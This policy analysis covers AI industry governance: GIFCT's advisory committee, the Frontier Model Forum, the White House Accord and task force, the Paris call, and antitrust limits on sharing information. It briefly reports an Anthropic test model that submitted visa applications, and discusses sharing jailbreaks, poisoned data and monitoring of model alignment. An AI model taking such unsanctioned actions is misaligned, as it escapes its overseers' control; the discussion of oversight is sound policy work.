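The committee's report on 2023 made 31 recommendations for the following year. They aimed to make GIFCT, the board and the committee more open with one another, to make the membership larger and more varied, and to strengthen the board. The next report, GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), reviews the results. It also records that the board and GIFCT may ignore the committee's advice as long as they give reasons.

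| What the committee wanted | What had happened by early 2025 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| More members | Seven joined in 2024, for a total of 32 | 44 members by November 2026 |
| More varied members | Many of the new ones were subsidiaries, and none was a platform with high evidence of terrorist content | Gaming, audio and AI companies joined in 2025 |
| A bigger board | New bylaws allowed five to seven companies, at least one of them small, but X's exit left three | Discord and Twitch joined for 2026, and the board planned another elected seat |
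| Incident response outside the United States | GIFCT extended it | 14 activations in 2025 and a record number in 2026 |

The committee accepted that some of the riskiest platforms may not want to join. Any voluntary forum has this problem, and advisers cannot solve it.

It is hard to tell how much of this the committee caused. GIFCT would probably have recruited more companies anyway. The board's expansion is the clearest case of outside advice taking effect, although GIFCT's annual report for 2025 credits it to an early human rights impact assessment, which the consultancy BSR carried out and GIFCT published in July 2021. The elected companies took their seats for 2026, more than four years later, and neither Discord nor Twitch is a small platform.

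The right to a written reply has also worked imperfectly. The terms set no deadline for the board's response and do not require GIFCT to publish it. GIFCT's *Governance* page links to the committee's reports for 2023 and 2024 but to only one board response, listed after the 2023 report. The 2024 report, which included priorities for 2025, did not arrive until March 11, 2025. The current terms ask for the annual report by the end of the third quarter, which gives the board time to use it.

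After 2024 the committee replaced its long list of recommendations with three priorities and took on tasks such as giving member companies quarterly threat briefings and a way to ask it questions directly. This probably makes the committee more welcome, but it also makes its volunteers partly unpaid consultants. The time they spend preparing briefings leaves them less time to check whether GIFCT keeps its promises.

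The committee's duty to check member companies also became less explicit. *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025), GIFCT's call for new members, listed evaluating whether member companies keep their commitments among the committee's responsibilities. The 2026 terms do not list this responsibility, though they ask the committee to advise on the membership criteria and assess GIFCT's own progress.

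### The committee in 2026

Under the 2026 terms, at least 60% of the committee must come from non-governmental entities. Two versions of GIFCT's governance page, both of which name the 2026 board, list the same six governments and two international bodies, but one lists ten civil society members and the other only three.

It is unclear which list is newer. If the shorter one is, civil society members had become a minority, even with the chair counted among them, on a body whose terms require them to be a majority.

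A larger change came in November 2026, when GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council, with the aim of moving to a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". This could mean bringing in a specialist on gaming or AI when a question needs one, which is hard for a committee with three-year seats. It could also mean that GIFCT picks its advisers for each occasion, which would return outsiders to only being consulted. Which of these happens depends on whether the council keeps the duty to reply, the minutes and the chair's place at board meetings. There is a small hint of distance in GIFCT's accounts of its annual member meeting. *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025) lists the advisory committee among the participants and says that its chair spoke in the opening session, while the account of the 2026 meeting mentions only the member companies and the board's leadership.

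In an open letter to the four founding companies, published by the Association for Progressive Communications, civil society groups that stayed outside GIFCT asked for more detail on its membership, its activities and its relationship with governments. They also warned that automated removal destroys evidence of war crimes and silences legitimate reporting. A committee that includes governments does not fully address their concerns, because some of those concerns were about governments.

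### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI went further than GIFCT by giving outsiders votes. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to develop good practice in AI, and Apple joined soon afterwards. Its members also include non-profits and universities. The founders promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors, and the first outside directors included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation. If such a board decides by simple majority, the corporate directors cannot pass anything on their votes alone.

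Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw civil society's role within the partnership shrinking.

The complaint points to a limit on what board seats can do, though one resignation does not prove that the partnership failed, and many other non-profits stayed. Directors control only what their organisation controls, and the partnership could publish recommendations but not make a company follow them. Outside directors of the Frontier Model Forum could likewise influence its papers, its remaining grants and probably its admissions, but they could not delay the release of a model.

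### The case for reserved seats

Nguyen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that a US body for evaluating frontier models should reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations from the start. Their main concern was whether anyone would believe the body's results.

They think officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding set international standards. They add that ordinary people would have little confidence in tests that covered the worries of industry and the security services but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Reserved seats would bring those concerns in, and protected funding would pay for assessments of matters such as privacy. They also argue that American models have to compete abroad with cheaper ones, and that a safety endorsement helps sell them only if foreign buyers respect it.

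The funding matters as much as the seats. A privacy group with a vote but no money for tests could object to a plan but could not show that a model leaks personal data. The proposal leaves difficult details open, including the number of seats, which organisations would fill them, and who would choose them. Public interest groups disagree about AI, and some would refuse to join any body that approves frontier models.

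The case for outside influence is weaker for the Frontier Model Forum, which does not certify anything. As with funding, outside influence matters more for the Forum's papers on thresholds than for its warnings about jailbreaks, because governments and other companies may treat the papers as the standard of reasonable care. The case would also be stronger if the Forum widened its scope to include societal harms.

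### Objections to giving outsiders a role

Companies' most likely objection is confidentiality. Members tell each other about unpatched weaknesses and about dangerous abilities they have found in unreleased models, and every additional reader raises the risk of a leak. Nguyen and colleagues themselves expect a body with access to every laboratory's unreleased models to become a major target for spies.

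However, confidentiality is a good reason to keep outsiders out of the jailbreak channel but a poor reason to have no advisory board, because it affects only part of a forum's work. An adviser can judge whether a threshold is too lenient without seeing the prompt that defeats a safeguard. Similarly, GIFCT's committee reads minutes and board papers without needing to handle the terrorist content behind the hashes. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, findings that stay with the laboratory, and classified details for people with security clearance. The Frontier Model Forum already has a similar scheme for biological test results, with a middle tier for trusted experts that could include a few advisers.

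Outsiders can also slow a forum down. GIFCT's committee needs 60% of its members present to start a meeting, and they live in many time zones. A forum should not wait for a quarterly meeting to warn its members about an attack, but most of what an advisory board would discuss is less urgent. The delays so far have had other causes. The Frontier Model Forum took twenty months to produce an information-sharing agreement with no outside advisers involved, and GIFCT's companies took years to enlarge their own board.

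The most serious objection to advisory boards comes from civil society. A respected organisation that joins a board improves the board's reputation, and the companies can mention its presence when they defend a decision that it opposed and could not change. Its staff also lose time for campaigning and research when they read board papers. Access Now's departure shows that some groups eventually decide membership is not worthwhile.

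An advisory board's usefulness depends heavily on whether its members can disagree in public. GIFCT's terms do not require its committee to be unanimous, and they allow it to report dissenting views with its majority decisions. But they also require members to give advice with a single voice through the chair or the secretariat, and the misconduct clause could make members cautious about voicing criticism outside the committee. An advisory board for the Frontier Model Forum would need clearer protection: a right to publish its advice, a deadline for the Forum's board to reply in writing, and a rule that criticism of the Forum or its members is never grounds for removal. The companies could grant all of this without giving up a vote, and the 2023 promise of an advisory board was broad enough to include it.

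## How governments take part

Governments are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, and none is known to hold a seat or a vote. The Forum deals with officials mostly by commenting on their draft guidance and giving evidence when they ask.

### The consortium, the comments and the hearing

On February 8, 2024, the Frontier Model Forum became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations brought together to advise on how to test AI systems. The institute was a new unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Forum has a similar focus,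 so the change probably affected it little. The consortium's fate is less clear. When Meserole described the existing channels between developers and the US government in June 2026, he named CAISI but not the consortium.

The Forum has also sent five written responses to US bodies:

- **September 9, 2024:** on NIST's draft guidance about the misuse of powerful general-purpose models.
- **December 3, 2024:** on the AI Safety Institute's questions about chemical and biological AI models.
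- **March 14, 2025:** on the national AI Action Plan.
- **September 12, 2025:** on NIST's outline of a standard for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems.
- **March 9, 2026:** on CAISI's questions about the security of AI agents.

Anyone can answer requests like these, so the comments give the Forum no special access. But an answer that six rival developers can all accept probably carries more weight than most. The Forum can try to influence a definition or a test method before the agency settles it. The agency does not have to follow the Forum's technical advice, but it would struggle to collect the same advice from each company separately.

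Meserole testified to the House cybersecurity subcommittee on June 4, 2026, alongside a Google threat-intelligence executive, the head of a software security company and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He argued that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos should not have surprised anyone. Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. At the start of 2026, the leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. This context is useful to legislators, but it came from a body whose members build the models, and a software engineering score is only indirect evidence of hacking ability.

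Meserole also asked policymakers to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and to explain what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He wanted to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to an agency. He did not endorse a bill, but the Forum's members would benefit directly from clear answers.

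No government is known to be a party to the Forum's information-sharing agreement, so the agreement delivers only part of what the founders promised in 2023. Officials rely on what the Forum publishes and on the developers, many of which have voluntary arrangements with CAISI. A government that can deal directly with Anthropic or Google has little practical need to join the Forum.

### Early access to new models

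Two days before the hearing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers, which works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
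2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and officials choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model, so a developer can decline to take part.

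Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the largest companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House on August 4, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework apparently covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies would submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials would then review it in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who used it. During the review, the company's own employees might have only limited access to the model.

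Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. Larkfield, the imaginary open-weight developer, would avoid a delay, but its customers might come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know what it contains. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge instead of the national security apparatus. Thierer's description seems premature while developers can still launch without a review, but it would become accurate if large customers began to require one. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since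 developers could train on them. The case for hiding which kinds of model count seems weaker, and the Frontier Model Forum publishes its own definition.

The White House order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning, checks that flaws are real, sets priorities for repairs and helps distribute patches. Without this coordination, if three companies' models found the same flaw in a program that hospitals use, its maintainers would receive three reports and might spend a week on a less serious flaw first.

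The two can coexist because the clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software and the Forum's channel deals with weaknesses in AI models. But the clearinghouse is a new channel of the kind Meserole hoped policymakers would avoid. It was due to exist by early July, but it is unclear what it has done since.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration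 officials helped shape the text before the lunch. Zuckerberg therefore did much to decide how demanding the promises were, even though his own company would have to carry them out.

The one-page text describes four layers of control. The table's last column gives the dates that the companies accepted at a December 3 meeting with officials (CNA, 2026).

| Layer | What each company should do | Date |
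|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and get problems fixed | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
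| External auditor or evaluator | Let an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes what they find | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance by January 31, 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards and good practice, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum has done this since 2023. The main difference is that the new meetings include Nvidia and xAI. The published text does not provide for a chair, a staff or a budget, so the companies could easily hand the work to an existing body or to the self-regulator that three of them were planning. The law firm Crowell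 & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. According to the text, "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal is right that the Accord gives a harmed person no grounds to sue. It may still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised an audit will find it awkward not to have one.

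The administration had also changed its position somewhat. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump officials had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. By signing the Accord, the president endorsed the principle of outside evaluation, which several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already accepted.

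### The task force and its dates

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to follow up on the Accord. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter establishing it for 120 days. If the period began that day, it ends on February 12, 2027. The members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules. A working group under Clayton and the national cyber director oversees the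 Accord.

The list of groups that the task force promised to hear changed within two weeks. It first included consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). After the first meeting, the White House named AI companies, "consumer protection groups and civil liberties advocates", other industry stakeholders and law enforcement agencies, but not religious organisations, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Neither list gives any group the right to see a draft or receive a reply, so these groups have only the weakest form of influence, consultation at the task force's discretion.

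Michael's committee is designing a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Forum's members already share jailbreaks with each other, so a company that finds one might soon have to report it to both the other members and the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. The first case before them concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

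The Accord had no timetable until the December 3 meeting, and the dates make it easier to see whether the companies are keeping their word. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported firm deadlines for the auditors and January targets for standards and board reviews. However, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls to be audited, and it is unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or write their own. The White House used its weakest wording, "will aim to", for the board committees, the only layer that can put pressure on a chief executive. Even a firm date would not change much at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors.

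### Invitation and criteria

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed, according to Hindustan Times. The Forum and the Accord each have six companies, four of which belong to both. Microsoft and Amazon belong only to the Forum, and Nvidia and xAI only to the Accord.

To sign the Accord, a developer needed only an invitation to the White House and a willingness to sign. This brought in xAI, which would have trouble showing the Forum a review process that can stop a release. Including such companies is an advantage for a set of promises about safety controls, because the companies with the weakest controls have the most to fix. Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and a text meant for the whole industry to accept cannot be very strict.

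But the invitation did not bring in every company that qualified. The Accord's commitments are for companies that both train and deploy frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest companies that run AI models for customers, did not join. It is unclear why. One possibility is that neither saw itself as primarily a developer of such models, and another is that an outside auditor and a board committee take more effort than anything the Forum requires. Microsoft does not object to voluntary pledges in general. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists it among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that a British foundation drafted after King Charles III invited AI companies to a meeting in Scotland.

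Entry by invitation also gives the host considerable power. A small developer that is not on the guest list has no way to qualify, however careful it is, and a company may sign to stay on good terms with a president whose agencies investigate it and buy its products. Published criteria should prevent both problems, but the Forum's are so loosely worded, and its decisions so private, that an applicant may not notice much difference. A company cannot find out in advance whether either body would admit it.

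### The Paris call

In November 2026, six states and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, according to BetaKit. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down their systems when something goes badly wrong. The signatories also promised to disclose the capabilities, limits and risks of frontier models and to follow common technical standards. Others can still sign the declaration.

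| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Member | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Member | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Member | Attended, did not sign | Not known |
| Amazon | Member | Attended, did not sign | Not known |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Signed | Not known |
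| xAI | Not a member | Signed | Not known |
| Mistral | Not a member | Not signed | Signed |
| Cohere | Not a member | Not signed | Signed |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all three. Mistral's signature is the most surprising, given the Future of Life Institute's criticism of its leaders.

Governments and companies signed the same commitments in the Paris call because, according to the declaration, no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". Trump also signed the Accord, but only the companies made commitments in it. In practice the Paris call may differ little from the Accord. Only companies can carry out most of its duties, such as disclosing a model's limits or switching it off, and it is unclear what Norway or Bahrain would have to do or who would enforce the call. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading countries in AI, signed.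 The call does give smaller states a text to hold companies to, which none of them has through the Forum.

### Whether officials should have a seat

Officials know things that companies do not. The NSA's tests of hacking ability are classified, and intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to build a biological weapon. Without this knowledge, a Forum working group could easily set the wrong threshold. Officials can also speak for people who are not part of the Forum's discussions.

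In July, Nguyen and two colleagues argued for reserved seats on an evaluation body. In October he wrote *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) for the Council on Foreign Relations. He expects companies to concentrate on whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and whether people can control it. National security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal data. He proposes that an industry self-regulator have a link to a national laboratory that can test frontier models, and a separate membership category for government laboratories, public interest groups and firms that deploy AI in finance and health care. These members would advise on standards. If the companies rejected their advice, the members could publish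 their objections or take them to an overseer chosen by the task force. Allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could also comment.

The strongest argument for keeping governments at a distance is that members of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other about failures, and would probably share less if a possible investigator were listening. On the US AI task force, Michael's committee would collect reports of hacks and jailbreaks, while Ferguson, who heads the FTC, leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the government would pursue wrongdoing through the FTC or the Justice Department. Companies would therefore be giving early warnings to people who work with those who could sue over them.

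Government priorities also change quickly. The AI Safety Institute was given a new name and mission within a year and a half of launching its consortium, and Trump went from calling fears about AI a "hoax" to signing an accord about them. A forum that had built its work around one administration would have to start again with the next. The Forum would also have to decide which governments to admit. Its members sell their products all over the world, and European officials could reasonably object if the United States had a seat and the European Union did not. Finally, an official who had helped write the Forum's guidance might find it harder to demand something stricter later.

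A vote on the Forum's board would give a government little influence. If the Forum added one government director to its six company directors and decided by simple majority, that director's vote would change the outcome only when the companies split three to three. Otherwise, the government would be associated with decisions it could not change. It already has laws, contracts and its own testing as tools outside the Forum.

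The Forum would probably do better to admit governments as observers without a vote. Technical staff from CAISI and its foreign counterparts could join the working groups that write about thresholds, stay out of the jailbreak channel, and publish any objections the Forum ignored. This would give the Forum some of the officials' knowledge without having an investigator present when members discuss their failures. Supervision by a public agency is much easier to justify for a body that punishes its members, because a company that loses its right to sell a product needs someone other than its competitors to hear its appeal.

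## Competition law: excluding rivals and sharing information

The members of the Frontier Model Forum sell competing products, so antitrust law applies to agreements among them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and a customer or rival who loses money can sue for three times the loss plus legal fees. The Forum's separate corporate form would probably not protect its members, because courts generally treat rules that competitors adopt through an association as agreements among them.

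Almost every contract restrains trade a little, and the Supreme Court has long read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, describes two ways of identifying them. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or jointly cutting output, are illegal "per se", which means that a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. Courts judge most joint bodies under the more lenient rule of reason. As the Supreme Court described it in Ohio v. American Express (2018), the test has three steps:

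1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would have achieved the same benefit.

Safety does not automatically count as a benefit in the second step. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already settled that question. A safety forum can therefore argue that customers buy more of a product they trust, but not that the world would be safer with less competition.

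### Four cases on membership and standards

Associated Press v. United States (1945) concerned a news agency owned jointly by more than 1,200 newspapers. Members could not sell news to outsiders. A member could object to an applicant that competed with it in the same city. The applicant then needed a majority vote of the members and had to make a large payment, which would have exceeded a million dollars in New York. The government sued in 1942 after the members voted down the Chicago Sun, a new rival to the Chicago Tribune.

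The Supreme Court held that these bylaws were illegal, even though the Sun could buy news from other agencies. Under the court order, the Associated Press could still choose its members, but its bylaws had to state that an applicant's effect on competition with existing members would not be considered.

In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone wires to Harold Silver, a nonmember securities dealer in Texas who depended on them for quick quotes and trades. The Court accepted that the exchange's legal duty to police its members' conduct could justify some collective refusals to deal. But it held the exchange liable because it had given Silver no notice, refused to explain its decision and given him no chance to reply. Requiring a body to explain its decisions makes it harder to exclude someone for improper reasons.

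Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985) limited that principle. About 100 office-supply retailers ran a purchasing cooperative that bought in bulk and shared the profits among its members. The cooperative expelled Pacific Stationery without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific thought this was because it also sold wholesale, while the cooperative said it was because Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it no longer received a share of the profits. A unanimous Court decided that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion automatically illegal. To establish that it was, Pacific would have had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors could not do without. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to be judged under the rule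 of reason.

Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988) concerned a standard, the electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many states and cities copy into law. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit (the pipe that protects electrical wiring), wanted the code to approve plastic as well as steel. A panel of the association approved the proposal. Before the members' final vote, Allied Tube and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and paid more than $100,000 to get them to the meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

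The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. They argued that they were in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law allows. The Court disagreed because private companies with a financial interest in the result had made the decision. The jury's award of $3.8 million, which the law trebles, stood.

### What makes an admission rule safe

The cases suggest five protections for a forum that turns applicants away. The table sets them beside what the Frontier Model Forum has published.

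| Protection | Main case | The Forum's published position |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria that serve the body's purpose | Northwest Wholesale Stationers | Published and tied to safety, but loosely worded |
| An applicant's threat to members' sales plays no part | Associated Press | No such rule published |
| Reasons, and a chance to answer them | Silver | None published |
| Outsiders can compete without what the body controls | Northwest Wholesale Stationers | Guidance is free to read, but warnings go only to members |
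| Interested companies cannot capture a standard | Allied Tube | The Forum's papers are not binding, and it has not published how it approves them |

The fourth protection probably matters most. A company can build and sell a frontier model without belonging to the Forum, as xAI does. While that is true, a rejected applicant would have to prove actual harm to competition, which is slow and expensive. If insurers, large customers or governments began to expect membership, the Forum would control access to the market, and its private admissions process would become a serious legal weakness.

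The Forum could add the other protections with little effort and without lowering its standards. It could send every rejected applicant a letter giving the reasons, allow a written reply, and have its staff or an outside panel recommend a decision. It could also copy the Associated Press order into its bylaws.

### The statute on joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act softens liability without removing it. Congress passed the original version in 1984 for joint research, added joint production in 1993, and extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004. It changes the ordinary rules in three ways:

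- Courts must judge the activities it covers under the rule of reason, so they cannot treat them as illegal per se.
- Participants who notify the Justice Department and the FTC pay only actual damages if they lose, instead of three times the amount.
- A defendant can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

If Larkfield, the imaginary open-weight developer, proved that being unlawfully excluded from a research venture had cost it $20 million, it would ordinarily receive $60 million. If the venture had notified the agencies, Larkfield would instead receive $20 million plus interest. In either case, the venture's members would also pay Larkfield's legal fees.

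The Act covers experiments, testing, and the exchange of research information. It does not cover most marketing agreements, or exchanges about prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably need. For standards, the law protects only organisations whose procedures include openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, and it does not protect the companies that take part. The Frontier Model Forum, which has six members and no published right of appeal, would struggle to qualify. Its joint work on test methods could more plausibly count as research.

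To get the limit on damages, a venture must notify the agencies within 90 days of signing its agreement, and the agencies then publish a notice. MLCommons filed on January 29, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026). No comparable notice for the Forum is known. The Forum's descriptions of its information-sharing agreement mention antitrust compliance but no filing, so it is unclear whether it uses the Act. For an agreement signed in March 2025, a filing would have been due by the end of June that year.

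### Official guidance in the United States and Europe

US companies have had no general official guidance on working with competitors since December 2024. That month, the departing Biden administration withdrew guidelines that the two antitrust agencies had issued in 2000, according to AI Central's newsletter essay *The “Safety” Cartel*. The guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. Six companies that include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have qualified, so the Forum probably lost less from the withdrawal than smaller firms did.

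The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. Eichelberger (2026), in *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*, reported that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted "clear, stable guidance". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. The Frontier Model Forum's list of its public comments, which ran to March 2026, includes none on this inquiry, though the outcome could affect the Forum more than most of the subjects it did comment on.

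A narrower 2014 statement by the two agencies still helps. It said companies could properly share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of malicious software. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm note, reports that the statement distinguished this from sharing prices, costs, output or strategic plans. The note adds that such guidance governs only how the agencies use their discretion. Judges may find it persuasive, but it does not stop a private lawsuit.

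On September 17, 2026, Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies are asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Both reports could be accurate if the companies had gone to agencies other than the Justice Department.

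A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. This suits the Forum well because it could submit the text of its sharing agreement or a proposed admission rule. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts mostly opposed an antitrust exemption for AI safety but thought that letters or guidance would help. One panellist pointed to industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The panel's lack of enthusiasm for an exemption is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby.

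The EU reaches similar results under different rules. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring gains, share them fairly with consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat standard-setting as generally safe if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can obtain it on fair terms. The Forum's papers meet the last two conditions more easily than the first two. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions newer EU guidance, but that guidance covers exclusion by dominant companies, not cooperation.

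### The March 2025 information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could lawfully tell each other. Before the agreement existed, it had arranged smaller exchanges. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated March 28, 2025, sets out three categories:

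| Category | Examples the Forum gives |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images built to make a model misbehave), poisoned training data |
| Threats | People or groups that may attack a model, the routes they use, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model acting on its own |

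Sharing is voluntary and limited to the six member firms. No published rule requires a member to report a flaw, and it is unclear whether every member receives everything that is shared or the sender can choose the recipients.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that recipients may use the information only to detect threats, train models more safely, prepare for incidents, test models, strengthen safeguards, do safety research, write internal safety policies, monitor for misuse, and find weaknesses in their own systems. If one member discovers a phrase that makes several models explain how to grow a pathogen, another can add the phrase to its tests and train its model to refuse. The second member may not use the warning to tell hospitals that the first member's model is unsafe and that they should switch.

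The Forum has not published a list of excluded subjects, but prices, customers, costs and release dates, which antitrust lawyers worry about most, fall outside all three categories. The restriction on use is a second safeguard, because competitors can do less harm with information they may use only for defence.

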